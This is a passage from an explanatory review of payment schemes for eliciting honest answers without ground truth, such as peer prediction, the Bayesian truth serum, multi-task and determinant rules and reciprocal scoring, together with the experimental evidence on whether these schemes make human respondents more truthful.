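|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 100% | 56% | 81% | 68% |
| 66% | 100% | 32% | 68% | 62% |

The last two columns give the probability that the first reviewer would assign to the third reviewer approving if she also knew the second reviewer's impression. Under the Brier score, she does best with whichever forecast is nearer to her belief. In both rows, the nearer forecast is 100% if she is convinced and the lower figure if she is not. Each reviewer also earns a score for her own prediction. The total is always between 0 and 2, so no one owes money.

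Choice matching, which Prelec also helped to devise, is easier to explain. Each respondent gives an answer and a prediction. Her pay depends partly on her own prediction score and partly on the average prediction score of the others who gave the same answer. If an unconvinced reviewer approves, the second part depends on the scores of people who predicted 78%, which she thinks is too high. With the logarithmic score, she would expect −0.679 from that part, compared with −0.641 if she rejected. Peer prediction gives the same figures, but here the reviewers supply the forecasts of 78% and 66% themselves. The incentive is just as weak, and it depends on people with the same opinion making similar predictions.

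These schemes still require respondents to have a common prior. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop this assumption by asking for two predictions. A reviewer sees the title and abstract and predicts how likely a colleague is to approve, then reads the whole paper and predicts again. The editor records an approval if her prediction rises and a rejection if it falls, and scores both predictions against the verdict recorded for the colleague. The optimist from the earlier example would start at 84% and drop to 75% after reading an unconvincing paper, so the editor would correctly record a rejection.

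Respondents have to make the first prediction before they form an impression, which rules out most opinion polls. The method is also sensitive to rounding. A convinced reviewer with the standard prior raises their prediction only from 75% to 78%, and someone who rounds to the nearest ten might say 80% both times.

*Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) extends the approach to questions with more than two answers. In a panel of three, the first reviewer gives a verdict, and the second sees it and predicts the third's verdict. The accuracy of that prediction determines part of the first two reviewers' pay, so a false verdict lowers the first reviewer's pay by misleading the second. Each reviewer takes each role in turn.

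| Scheme | Respondents report | Editor must know the prior | Respondents must share a prior | Panel size | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Answer | No | Yes | 2 or more | Any number |
| Peer prediction | Answer | Yes | Yes | 2 or more | Any number |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answer and prediction | No | Yes | Large | Any number |
| Robust version for small panels | Answer and prediction | No | Yes | 3 or more | Two |
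| Predictions before and after | Two predictions | No | No | 2 or more | Two |
| Zhang and Chen's scheme | Answer, then prediction | No | Yes | 3 or more | Any number |

Output agreement looks undemanding in this table, but it is the only scheme there that elicits just common knowledge.

### What no payment can do

Waggoner and Chen's impossibility proof shows why every scheme for eliciting private opinions needs some assumption about what respondents know. Suppose one reviewer is an expert and the others know nothing about the claim, so their answers don't depend on whether it is true. If the editor's payment formula takes no account of what the respondents know, the average payment for each report the expert could give is the same whatever she has discovered. A report that pays best when she finds the claim sound therefore also pays best when she finds it flawed. The editor can pay a flat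 fee, which gives her no reason to lie, but can't ensure that she earns more by being honest than by lying.

Zhang and Chen prove that even an editor who knows the prior cannot elicit some kinds of information. Suppose a reviewer can reject a paper because its proof fails or because its data are faulty, and either discovery would leave her with the same expectations about her colleagues' reports. Any given report then has the same expected payment whichever flaw she found, so no formula can make her strictly prefer to give the true reason. When different signals lead to different expectations, an editor who knows the prior can always make honesty the best strategy in equilibrium, using a generalised form of peer prediction. An editor who doesn't know the prior may be able to learn something about it from answers to many similar questions, which is the basis of another family of schemes.

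### Honest reviewers can still be wrong

At best, these payments get people to report their impressions honestly, and those impressions can still be wrong. In the reviewer example, an honest panel approves a false claim by 60% to 40%.

The truth serum's scores help somewhat, because in this example the correct answer always earns the higher information score. But the score is based on much the same comparison as the surprisingly popular rule, and it can fail in the same way. With the technical claims described earlier, which are true but convince only 55% of reviewers, those who wrongly reject a claim earn more than those who rightly approve it, even though answering honestly is still everyone's best strategy.

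The payments also do little to encourage reviewers to find out more than their colleagues. The editor who pays $5,300 per point in peer prediction is paying just enough to make an hour's reading worth $50. A reviewer who spent a further week establishing beyond doubt whether the claim was true would predict her colleagues' verdicts only slightly better, so her expected pay would rise by less than $150.

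## Scoring agreement across many questions

An editor with many similar claims to check doesn't need to know in advance how often reviewers approve, because their verdicts on other claims reveal it. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh used this to take the profit out of approving everything. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe their rule, which needs two reviewers and at least three claims:

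1. The editor picks a claim that both reviewers judged, and gives each a point if their verdicts match.
2. The editor then compares one reviewer's verdict on a second claim with the other's verdict on a third, and takes the point away if those match.

The reviewers don't know which claims the editor will use for which step.

In the reviewer example, two honest reviewers agree on the same claim 67% of the time (both approve 58.5% of claims and both reject 8.5%). Their verdicts on different claims match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. An honest reviewer therefore earns 0.67 − 0.625 = 0.045 points on average. If both reviewers approve everything, their verdicts always match in both steps, and each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

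Faltings describes a later simplification by Zhang and Schoenebeck, which uses the same verdict in both steps. The editor compares the reviewer's verdict with a colleague's verdict on the same claim and with a colleague's verdict on a different claim. The table shows what a reviewer can expect if her colleagues are honest.

| Her impression | Colleagues who approve this claim | Colleagues who approve another claim | Score for approving | Score for rejecting |
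|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 78% | 75% | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Unconvinced | 66% | 75% | −0.09 | +0.09 |

When reviewers were paid only for agreement, unconvinced reviewers approved because 66% of their colleagues would. Under this scoring method, they have a reason to reject, because 66% is below the usual approval rate of 75%.

The rule also handles two problems that peer prediction on a single question could not solve. The optimist who thinks 80% of claims are true expects 75% of her colleagues to approve a claim that left her unconvinced, but she expects 84% to approve other claims, so she rejects it. Colleagues who approve everything also do less harm, because they are as likely to match her verdict on a different claim as on the same one and so add nothing to her expected score, whichever verdict she gives. Honest verdicts still give her the highest expected score as long as some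 colleagues read the claims. If none do, every verdict earns zero on average, so approving everything is still an equilibrium, though it is no longer profitable.

The editor must pay about $1,100 per point to make an hour's reading worth $50. If the editor adds a point to every score so that nobody owes money, the average review costs about $1,160, compared with $5,100 for peer prediction. But an expert who expects 80% of her colleagues to miss a fatal flaw still earns more by hiding it, because 80% is above the usual 75%.

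All this assumes that the claims look alike beforehand and that each reviewer treats them all the same way. Faltings finds this plausible for sensors and other automated sources, but not for people writing reviews.

### More than two answers

Exact agreement is too strict a test when answers come on a scale. Suppose two graders rate essays as poor, fair or good. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each pair of grades occurs than it would by chance.

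| | Second grader: poor | Second grader: fair | Second grader: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: poor | +7 | +3 | −10 |
| First grader: fair | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| First grader: good | −10 | −6 | +16 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.26 points. If both write "poor" for every essay they consider poor or fair, they also collect the two other +3 entries and earn 0.32.

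Shnayder and colleagues looked for this weakness in 325,523 grades that students gave each other on 104 questions in online courses. Honest grading is guaranteed to score highest only if, when one student gives a grade, another grader is less likely to give each of the other grades. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of the questions with more.

The correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues treats two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict. Honest graders' average score is then the sum of the positive entries in the table, and no other strategy can earn more. Graders who ignore the essays earn zero on average. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness.

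It permits ties. In the example, honesty now earns 0.32, and so does writing "poor" for fair essays, because the "poor" and "fair" rows have the same pattern of pluses and minuses. About half of the 104 questions had no two rows with the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that for some patterns no rule of this type can break all the ties.

The editor has to know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from the graders' answers. The editor can split the questions into two halves and score each half using the pattern found in the other, to stop graders from influencing how their own answers count. The number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

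### Paying for shared information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a general principle that covers these rules. Mutual information measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's, and is zero if they are unrelated. Nothing a reviewer does to her signal before reporting it, such as merging categories, adding random noise or reversing her verdicts, can increase what it reveals about a colleague's signal. This is the data processing inequality. So if the editor pays each reviewer the mutual information between her reports and a colleague's, no reviewer can gain by distorting what she saw.

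One simple measure of mutual information adds up how far the frequency of each pair of answers is from chance, ignoring signs. In the reviewer example, each of the four pairs is 0.0225 away from chance, for a total of 0.09. A reviewer's expected pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is half of this, 0.045. If she tosses a coin whenever a claim leaves her unconvinced, her expected pay falls to 0.0225. Kong and Schoenebeck show that peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum also fit the principle.

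The editor sees only a limited number of answers. Claude Shannon's measure of mutual information, the best known, cannot be used for exact payments because, as Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, no formula applied to a fixed number of answers will equal it on average.

### The determinant rule

Kong solved this problem in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) with a measure that four yes-or-no questions are enough to estimate. The editor divides four claims into two pairs. For each pair, the editor counts the claims that both reviewers approved (a), only the first approved (b), only the second approved (c) and neither approved (d), then calculates the determinant:

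ad − bc

Each determinant is 1 if both reviewers approved one claim and rejected the other. It is −1 if each reviewer approved only the claim that the other rejected, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two determinants. For honest reviewers in the example, each determinant averages 0.045, so the payment averages 0.045², or about 0.002.

If a reviewer distorts her verdicts, she multiplies the average determinant by some number between −1 and 1. Her average payment is multiplied by the square of that number, so distortion can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. This holds for any strategy her colleague uses, as long as the colleague uses it on every claim. Kong calls such a rule dominantly truthful. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule lacks this property, because an honest reviewer would lose points if her colleague reversed every verdict. The determinant rule multiplies two averages,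 and the reversal flips the sign of both, so their product stays the same.

The guarantee makes pay extremely erratic. In the reviewer example, the payment for four claims is zero almost 98% of the time. To make four hours of reading worth $200, the editor would have to pay about $99,000 per point. An honest reviewer would then win that sum 1.3% of the time and lose it 1.1% of the time.

A cautious reviewer would rather approve everything and earn nothing than risk a loss. The proofs don't cover this case because they rest on the assumption that people care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) drops that assumption and proposes a stricter standard. For any given score, honesty must give a reviewer at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. The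 determinant rule fails this standard in the example because approving everything is the surest way to avoid a loss.

Two papers from 2026 establish which rules of this kind are possible. In both, unrelated answers must earn nothing on average, and no one may gain by distorting a signal. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer questions, any rule that meets both conditions pays zero on average whatever people do. With four or five yes-or-no questions, the determinant measure is the only one that meets them, apart from changes of scale. With six, other measures become possible. Aznag and colleagues also reduce the variation in pay by averaging over every way of dividing the questions. They show that, for a fixed number of questions, no other formula for the determinant measure varies less.

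*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends these results to longer scales. With n possible answers, the editor needs at least 2n questions, so a five-star scale requires ten. If one reviewer gives stars out of five and the other only says yes or no, the first reviewer's expected pay must be zero. Even when both reviewers use scales of the same length, some informative answers earn nothing. For example, suppose reviewers may also answer "unsure", and an unsure reviewer's expectations about a colleague are midway between those of a reviewer who says yes and one who says no. The determinant is then zero, and Kong proves that every other rule meeting the conditions also pays zero.

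Kong offers a way round the limits if the editor accepts a weaker guarantee. A four-question rule works for scales of any length if the only dishonest strategies are to relabel answers, ignore the signal or mix the two. It does not rule out subtler distortions, such as merging two grades.

### Correcting for a colleague's errors

A reviewer who agrees with her colleagues may still be wrong. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) try to recover the score she would have received if the editor had known the truth. They use a colleague's verdict in place of the truth and correct for how often colleagues err.

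Let m be the chance that a colleague rejects a true claim and f the chance that she approves a false one. If T and F are the penalties that a proper scoring rule would give when the claim is true and false, the corrected penalties are

- colleague approves: [(1 − f)T − mF] ÷ (1 − f − m)
- colleague rejects: [(1 − m)F − fT] ÷ (1 − f − m)

In the reviewer example, m is 0.1 and f is 0.6. A reviewer who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true should receive a Brier penalty of 0.64 if it is true and 0.04 if it is false. The corrected penalty is 0.84 if her colleague approves the claim and −1.16, which is a reward, if the colleague rejects it. For a false claim, the average is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × (−1.16) = 0.04, and for a true claim it is 0.64, so both match the intended penalties. The correction adds noise because her penalty now varies by 2 points depending on one colleague's verdict.

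Because the score tracks the truth on average, it rewards finding out more better than peer prediction does. An hour's reading lowers a reviewer's expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.22. If the editor sets payments so that this improvement earns $50, a reviewer who then settles the question beyond doubt can expect to earn about $370 more, compared with less than $150 under peer prediction.

The editor can estimate the error rates by giving each claim to three reviewers and comparing their verdicts. Liu and Chen's method also requires the editor to know one fact about the whole set, such as whether true claims outnumber false ones. The method doesn't work if true and false claims are equally common, as they are in the reviewer example, but the editor could fix that by adding some claims with known answers.

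Colleagues must also have the same error rates on every claim, which is a serious restriction. The expert who finds a flaw that 80% of her colleagues will miss is again an example. The correction assumes that only 60% of them will approve a false claim. Her expected penalty is 0.67 if she says that the claim is certainly false and 0.33 if she says that it is certainly true, so she is still better off hiding the flaw.

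Liu and Chen tested their scores on seven sets of human judgments with known answers. The scores, calculated without those answers, ranked the judgments much as ordinary proper scores did. In data from a large forecasting competition, they also came close to participants' actual average Brier scores. These tests support using the method to find accurate people, but they provide little evidence about whether people answer more honestly when their pay depends on the scores.

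### When polish predicts colleagues better than quality does

So far, a reviewer could report only her impression of whether the claim is true. But real papers also have a length, a layout and a prose style. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such features undermine the whole approach.

Suppose half of the claims come from well-written papers, every reviewer can tell at a glance which ones, and the quality of the writing is unrelated to whether the claim is true. If all the reviewers approve the well-written claims and reject the rest, their verdicts match every time on the same claim and half the time on different claims. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, 11 times the score for honest reading. Under the determinant rule, they score more than 120 times as much as they would for honest reading.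 That rule's guarantee doesn't prevent this because it only covers reviewers who distort their impression of the claim, and these reviewers are judging the writing instead.

Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme has this problem if it relies only on reviewers' reports and the editor doesn't know how the signals are distributed. For any two signals that the scheme could elicit, the better-paid one could be irrelevant to quality, and the editor can't tell from the reports which one the reviewers are using. Even if both signals pay the same, reviewers will prefer the one that takes no work.

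A grader can sometimes score higher by judging an easier feature of the work, even when everyone else is conscientious. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which students grade essays, half of them good. Of the good essays, 80% are well written, compared with 20% of the bad ones. Students judge the writing correctly 90% of the time, but the content only 70% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, students who all judge content earn 0.08 points each. A student who checks only the writing while the others judge content earns 0.096, so honest grading is not an equilibrium.

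The student who checks the writing has good reason to, because writing indicates an essay's true quality 74% of the time, slightly more often than her own judgment of the content does. But if every student graded the writing, the average grade would misjudge a fifth of the essays, however many students took part. Averaging many honest grades for content would reveal which essays are good.

### Random checks against the truth

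Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler scheme. The editor checks a random sample of verdicts against a trusted expert's judgment, pays for accuracy on those, and pays a flat fee for the rest. A reviewer then has no reason to consider what her colleagues do. Gao and colleagues had earlier used such a scheme for three years to grade assignments in a large university class, and reported that it worked well.

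Gao and colleagues prove that, at least for the existing schemes they examined, using peer prediction for the unchecked claims instead of paying a flat fee never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The polish example shows why. Suppose a point is worth $1,000, and the editor scores a checked verdict with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the truth in place of a colleague's verdict. Honest reading then earns $150 on a checked claim and judging by polish earns nothing, so the editor has to check one claim in three to make an hour's reading worth $50.

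If the editor instead applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to the unchecked claims, reviewers who judge by polish earn $500 on each of them, while honest reviewers earn $45. Honest reviewers earn more overall only if the editor checks at least about 83% of the claims. With larger rewards, the flat-fee scheme could work with very few checks, but the combined scheme would always require checking at least 75% of the claims.

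This comparison counts only the number of checks and ignores the cost of rewards, which suits a teacher who hands out marks better than an editor who pays in cash. It also requires honesty to earn higher rewards than any other equilibrium, although reviewers who cannot talk to each other may never coordinate on polish.

Shnayder and colleagues accept the problem and state when it does not arise. Under correlated agreement, reviewers have no reason to switch signals if the intended one would earn them more than any alternative. The editor would have to know a good deal about the alternatives to be sure that it would.

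Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a scheme by the share of tasks an editor would have to check at random to motivate the same effort at the same cost. They cite simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided people were already working reasonably hard. But Xu and colleagues' model assumes that people report honestly and choose only how much effort to make. Peer prediction could reward a little more effort, as in their model, and still leave a whole group better off judging something else, which is the possibility Gao and colleagues examine.

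Kong and Schoenebeck reply to the problem of signals that take little effort to notice by assuming that careful reviewers know what careless ones will notice. The editor can then ask for both judgments, for example a grade for writing and a grade for content, and pay for agreement about content only among essays with the same grade for writing. In the polish example, this means comparing each claim with another that is equally polished. Reviewers who judge by polish then agree as often across different claims as on the same claim, so they earn nothing, while honest readers still earn 0.045.

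This works only if the editor knows which low-effort signals to ask about, or has enough answers to work them out, and at least two reviewers find the careful work worth the effort. Careful work can also add very little information. In a version of the essay example that includes length as a third signal, a student who judges the content shares only about 1% more information with her peers than one who stops after judging the writing. To reward the extra effort, Kong and Schoenebeck give information about content more than 700 times the weight of information about writing, so a slight error in estimating the information about content would greatly change a student's reward.

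## Whether the payments make people more honest

The proofs behind these payments assume that people know, or can work out, which answer will earn them the most on average. Real respondents may not behave this way. Lehmann reviewed experiments up to May 2025, found limited and generally weak evidence that any of these schemes makes people more truthful, and advises against using them yet in science, policy or business. The schemes have to improve on the flat fee that most surveys already pay, and Lehmann judges that people paid a flat fee mostly answer well enough.

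### Why the schemes are hard to test

To test whether a payment makes people honest, an experimenter has to know what the honest answers would be, but these payments are for questions where nobody knows them. Experimenters therefore need a stand-in for the truth, such as a list of invented names that nobody can really recognise.

Most of the formulas are also too complicated to explain to survey respondents, so researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to telling people that they are connected to a lie detector. Answers may then improve because people believe the announcement, or because they take more care when money is at stake, even if the formula itself has no effect.

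Most experiments also pay a fixed bonus to only the top third of scorers, which Lehmann says badly distorts the incentives. In the reviewer example, suppose the editor ranks a large panel by information score on one claim, pays the top third and breaks ties by lot. If the claim is false, the 40% who reject it tie for first place, and each has an 83% chance of a bonus. If it is true, the 90% who approve it tie, and each has a 37% chance. A convinced reviewer, who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true, wins 22% of the time by approving and 33% of the time by rejecting, so she does better to lie. Adding up scores over many claims should weaken this effect.

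Researchers still treat the method as established. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge the fairness of algorithms, paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest truth serum scores.

### Invented names and private coin flips

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people on two university campuses which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. They told the truth serum group that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal Science had published it. The top-scoring third of this group would each get $25. In the control group, a random third got $25. Some people in each group could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

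Without the truth serum, the ten-cent payment led people to claim more items, both real and invented. The truth serum group claimed fewer invented items than the controls and about as many real ones, even when they could earn the ten cents. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, so some of the improvement may have come from extra care.

Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments used real donations as the stand-in for truth. According to Lehmann, people who were giving real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, but with the truth serum they said 47%. An earlier experiment by Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect. In that experiment, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, about as much as warning people about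 the bias did.

The largest tests are in Frank, Cebrian and colleagues' *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). In one, 3,854 people each flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. If everyone had reported honestly, about 50% of the reported flips would have been tails. The control group reported 43% tails. A second group had read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would get 50 cents. They reported 47% tails.

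The announcement therefore removed a little over half of the apparent cheating, but the formula can hardly explain why. The truth serum rewards honesty only if a respondent's own signal changes what she expects others to say, and the result of one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. Lehmann points out that participants had no reason even to flip the coin.

Frank and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some people in the truth serum groups could see the current score for each possible answer, and others saw only the announcement. Both groups reported more honestly than the controls, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

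### Admitting to bad behaviour

In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked research psychologists whether they had used any of ten questionable research practices. Some received a link to Prelec's original article and an assurance that the scoring rewarded truthful answers. Because the survey was anonymous, the bonuses went to charity. Lehmann reports that the psychologists who received the assurance admitted to slightly more bad practice than the controls.

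Nobody knew what the psychologists had really done, so the researchers took more admissions as a sign of more honesty. Lehmann also notices that honesty is sure to pay best under the truth serum only if everyone else is honest. But the survey's designers expected some people to lie, since they asked respondents how many of their guilty colleagues would admit what they had done.

In *Does Truth Pay?* (2025), Neville and Williams tested the truth serum on 877 people, who rated their agreement with ten statements about sensitive subjects such as sexism and ageism. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that people would agree more with socially undesirable statements under the truth serum. People instead agreed less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust, made no difference.

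People who thought an algorithm was examining their answers may have tried harder to look good. Or Neville and Williams may have misjudged which answers people would find embarrassing. One statement was that younger people are usually more productive at work, which some respondents may have thought acceptable to say. Without a record of what people really believed, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

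Other surveys have given mixed results. Lehmann describes one by Schoenegger in which the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions, *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum*, found no effect. In a third survey, by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, people gave much the same answers about their health, well-being and language skills with the truth serum as with a flat fee.

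### Do respondents need to understand the formula?

Prelec suggested that researchers could simply assure respondents that honesty pays best, without explaining the truth serum. Forecasters paid by a proper scoring rule can rely on a similar assurance, but it may be false for the truth serum. Lehmann cites a survey of energy experts in which predicting that oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, earned a high score. Predicting a rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative score, so an expert who expected a rise in that range would have scored higher by giving one of those other answers.

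The best evidence that an unexplained formula can work comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. They told participants nothing about honesty but showed them their scores after each answer. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items.

They could have learned this from their scores. Suppose 10% of people claim to know an invented name and the group predicted 25%. Claiming to know it then earns ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92, and denying it earns ln(0.90/0.75), or +0.18. After a few such scores, people may stop claiming names they don't know. But this takes many similar questions with immediate scores, so people who answer only one question, or see their scores only after the survey, can't learn this way.

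Without such feedback, a formula that respondents don't understand can affect their answers only through what they believe about it. A researcher who made the same announcement but handed out the bonuses at random could therefore expect the same result. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same announcement but paying only one of them by the formula. Weaver and Prelec's 133-person experiment and the coin experiment did not test this, because their control groups heard no announcement. Lehmann also warns that if researchers overuse the claim, respondents may discover that it is not quite true and stop trusting them.

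### When players can see how to cheat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction with a Halloween game on Mechanical Turk. In each round, three or four players secretly received candy from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each player then told a clown which candy they had, and the clown paid them according to how their claim compared with the others'. The payment scheme was simple enough to show players in a full table, and they had to pass a quiz about the game. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. The researchers knew who had received which candy, so they could tell when players lied.

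The table shows four versions of the game, which lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Each player's bonus was their average reward per round.

| Payment rule | Expected bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all claim M&M's | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 | 46%, all claiming M&M's | About 5% |
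| Matching another player pays, both candies equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, claims compared with all the others | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
| Four players, very little for unanimous claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, all claiming M&M's | None |

Players found the profitable lies without speaking to each other. In the second version, both candies paid the same, but players tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The last two versions made unanimous claims unprofitable, which largely stopped players from coordinating but did not make them honest. In the third version, more than half of the players used a nearly random strategy, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated.

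Gao and colleagues also paid some people a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15% of players in the first version. The comparison is not entirely fair to peer prediction, because the flat-fee players played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to repeat what they had just seen. A reviewer on a flat fee, by contrast, can save hours by not reading the paper. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment, also from 2014, in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem.

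### Paying for effort

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a scheme that also rewards effort, which they called a peer prediction market in a 2024 draft. The asker announces an expected share of "yes" answers. People who answer "yes" gain the difference if the actual share is higher and lose it if the actual share is lower. The reverse applies to people who answer "no".

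In the reviewer example, the editor would announce 75% approval, and honest reviewers would expect to gain as much as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. But peer betting needs only one claim, as long as everyone accepts the starting figure.

In the first experiment, 210 American students looked at pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and guessed which box in each pair the computer had selected. Before guessing, they could see one ball drawn from the selected box only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. In Baillon and colleagues' example pair, seeing the ball would be worth about 8p on average to someone who expected the others to look as well.

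Students were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting under peer betting than for a flat fee. Paying them for picking the correct box, which requires ground truth, raised the likelihood by 23 points. In every group, including the flat-fee one, students who saw a ball typically picked the box it pointed to. Peer betting therefore increased effort but made little difference to honesty, which is unsurprising because nobody had a reason to lie.

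The second experiment gave people a mild reason to lie. In autumn 2020, 642 students in Britain said whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The starting figures were the previous week's answers. Peer betting raised the share who admitted to at least one such situation in the past week by about 10 percentage points in one week and 8 or 9 in the next. Showing the previous week's figures to people on a flat fee had no significant effect. Peer betting made no clear difference to the share who admitted to at least two such situations.

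Again, nobody knew what the students had really done. A student who expected more admissions than the week before, perhaps because this time people were betting, could make money by answering "true" whatever she had done. So some of the extra admissions may have been good bets rather than honest answers.

Groups could also exploit peer betting. Baillon and colleagues' rules cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, but one dissenter is enough to keep them in place. If 99% of a panel approved a claim when the editor had announced 75%, each approver would gain 24 points, compared with an average of 4.5 for honest reviewers. The box experiment showed no sign of this. Students who had not seen a ball split their choices in about the same proportions as the starting figures, but they could not watch each other's choices from round to round, as the Halloween players could.

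Simple rules can still confuse people. Lehmann reports that participants in the Covid-19 survey said they understood the survey less well under peer betting than on a flat fee. In a separate study, a very similar scheme, the Bayesian market, made answers no more truthful than a flat fee. Zawojska and Krawczyk used choice matching to ask Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels. Their version relied on residents believing that people who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation. Only 54% believed this, and 25% believed the opposite.

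## Rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays a forecaster more the closer she comes to the forecasts of another group. Karger and colleagues designed it for questions about the distant future and about untried policies. It resembles output agreement, except that the forecaster has to match the median of a whole group of people with a record of accuracy.

### Two groups of proven forecasters

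The organiser recruits people who have forecast well on questions with known answers, and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Teammates may share evidence and argue. Each person then submits her own forecast, and her prize shrinks as the squared distance between that forecast and the other team's median grows. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best plan is to do the same and report what she finds.

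Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may not do any research. If Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only when they all give the same number of pandemic deaths, they can all write 0 and win. Karger and colleagues remove this equilibrium by assuming that Anna always does serious modelling and that Bob and Charlie know it. Bob can then no longer win with 0, so he does the modelling too, provided that the prize is worth the effort and he expects everyone who does the work to reach the same number. One person who always does the modelling is enough in a group of any size, even if the others don't know who she is.

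But this argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to agree. Under the rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, a single forecaster like Anna changes very little. If she writes 500 million and the other eleven members of her team write 0, the median is still 0, and the opposing team has no reason to work. Forecasters have a reason to work only if they believe that more than half of the other team is conscientious, so the method depends heavily on whom the organiser recruits.

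Karger and colleagues consider four other ways forecasters might depart from their honest best guess. One is to adjust for the other team's bias. The researchers argue that people with strong records have been well calibrated on many subjects, so a forecaster who bets that such people are biased should expect to lose.

Forecasters rewarded for predicting another team's median also have an incentive to ignore private information. Suppose a forecaster has read a relevant article in a language that few people know. If the other team hasn't seen it, using it will only move her forecast away from their median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each opponent's chance is 1%, the whole team will miss it about 60%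 of the time. Even when someone finds the article, she has to persuade about half of her team before the median moves much.

The remaining two are laziness and collusion. They suggest countering laziness by choosing forecasters who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to the team's discussion, and running a separate contest for the best written reasoning. To prevent collusion, the organiser can keep team membership secret, monitor how people reach their forecasts, and use more than two teams. The measures against laziness would help just as much if the organiser paid a flat fee.

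### A trial on questions with answers

To test whether people forecast well under reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues first used questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021 they asked members of the public to predict ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. For each quantity, participants gave a central forecast, which they thought the outcome was equally likely to be above or below, and four other numbers marking out a range.

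Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. The Brier group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts came to the actual outcomes. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had ranked in the top 2% in several forecasting tournaments. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

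The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower is better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.)

| Group | Error of central forecast | Error of all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
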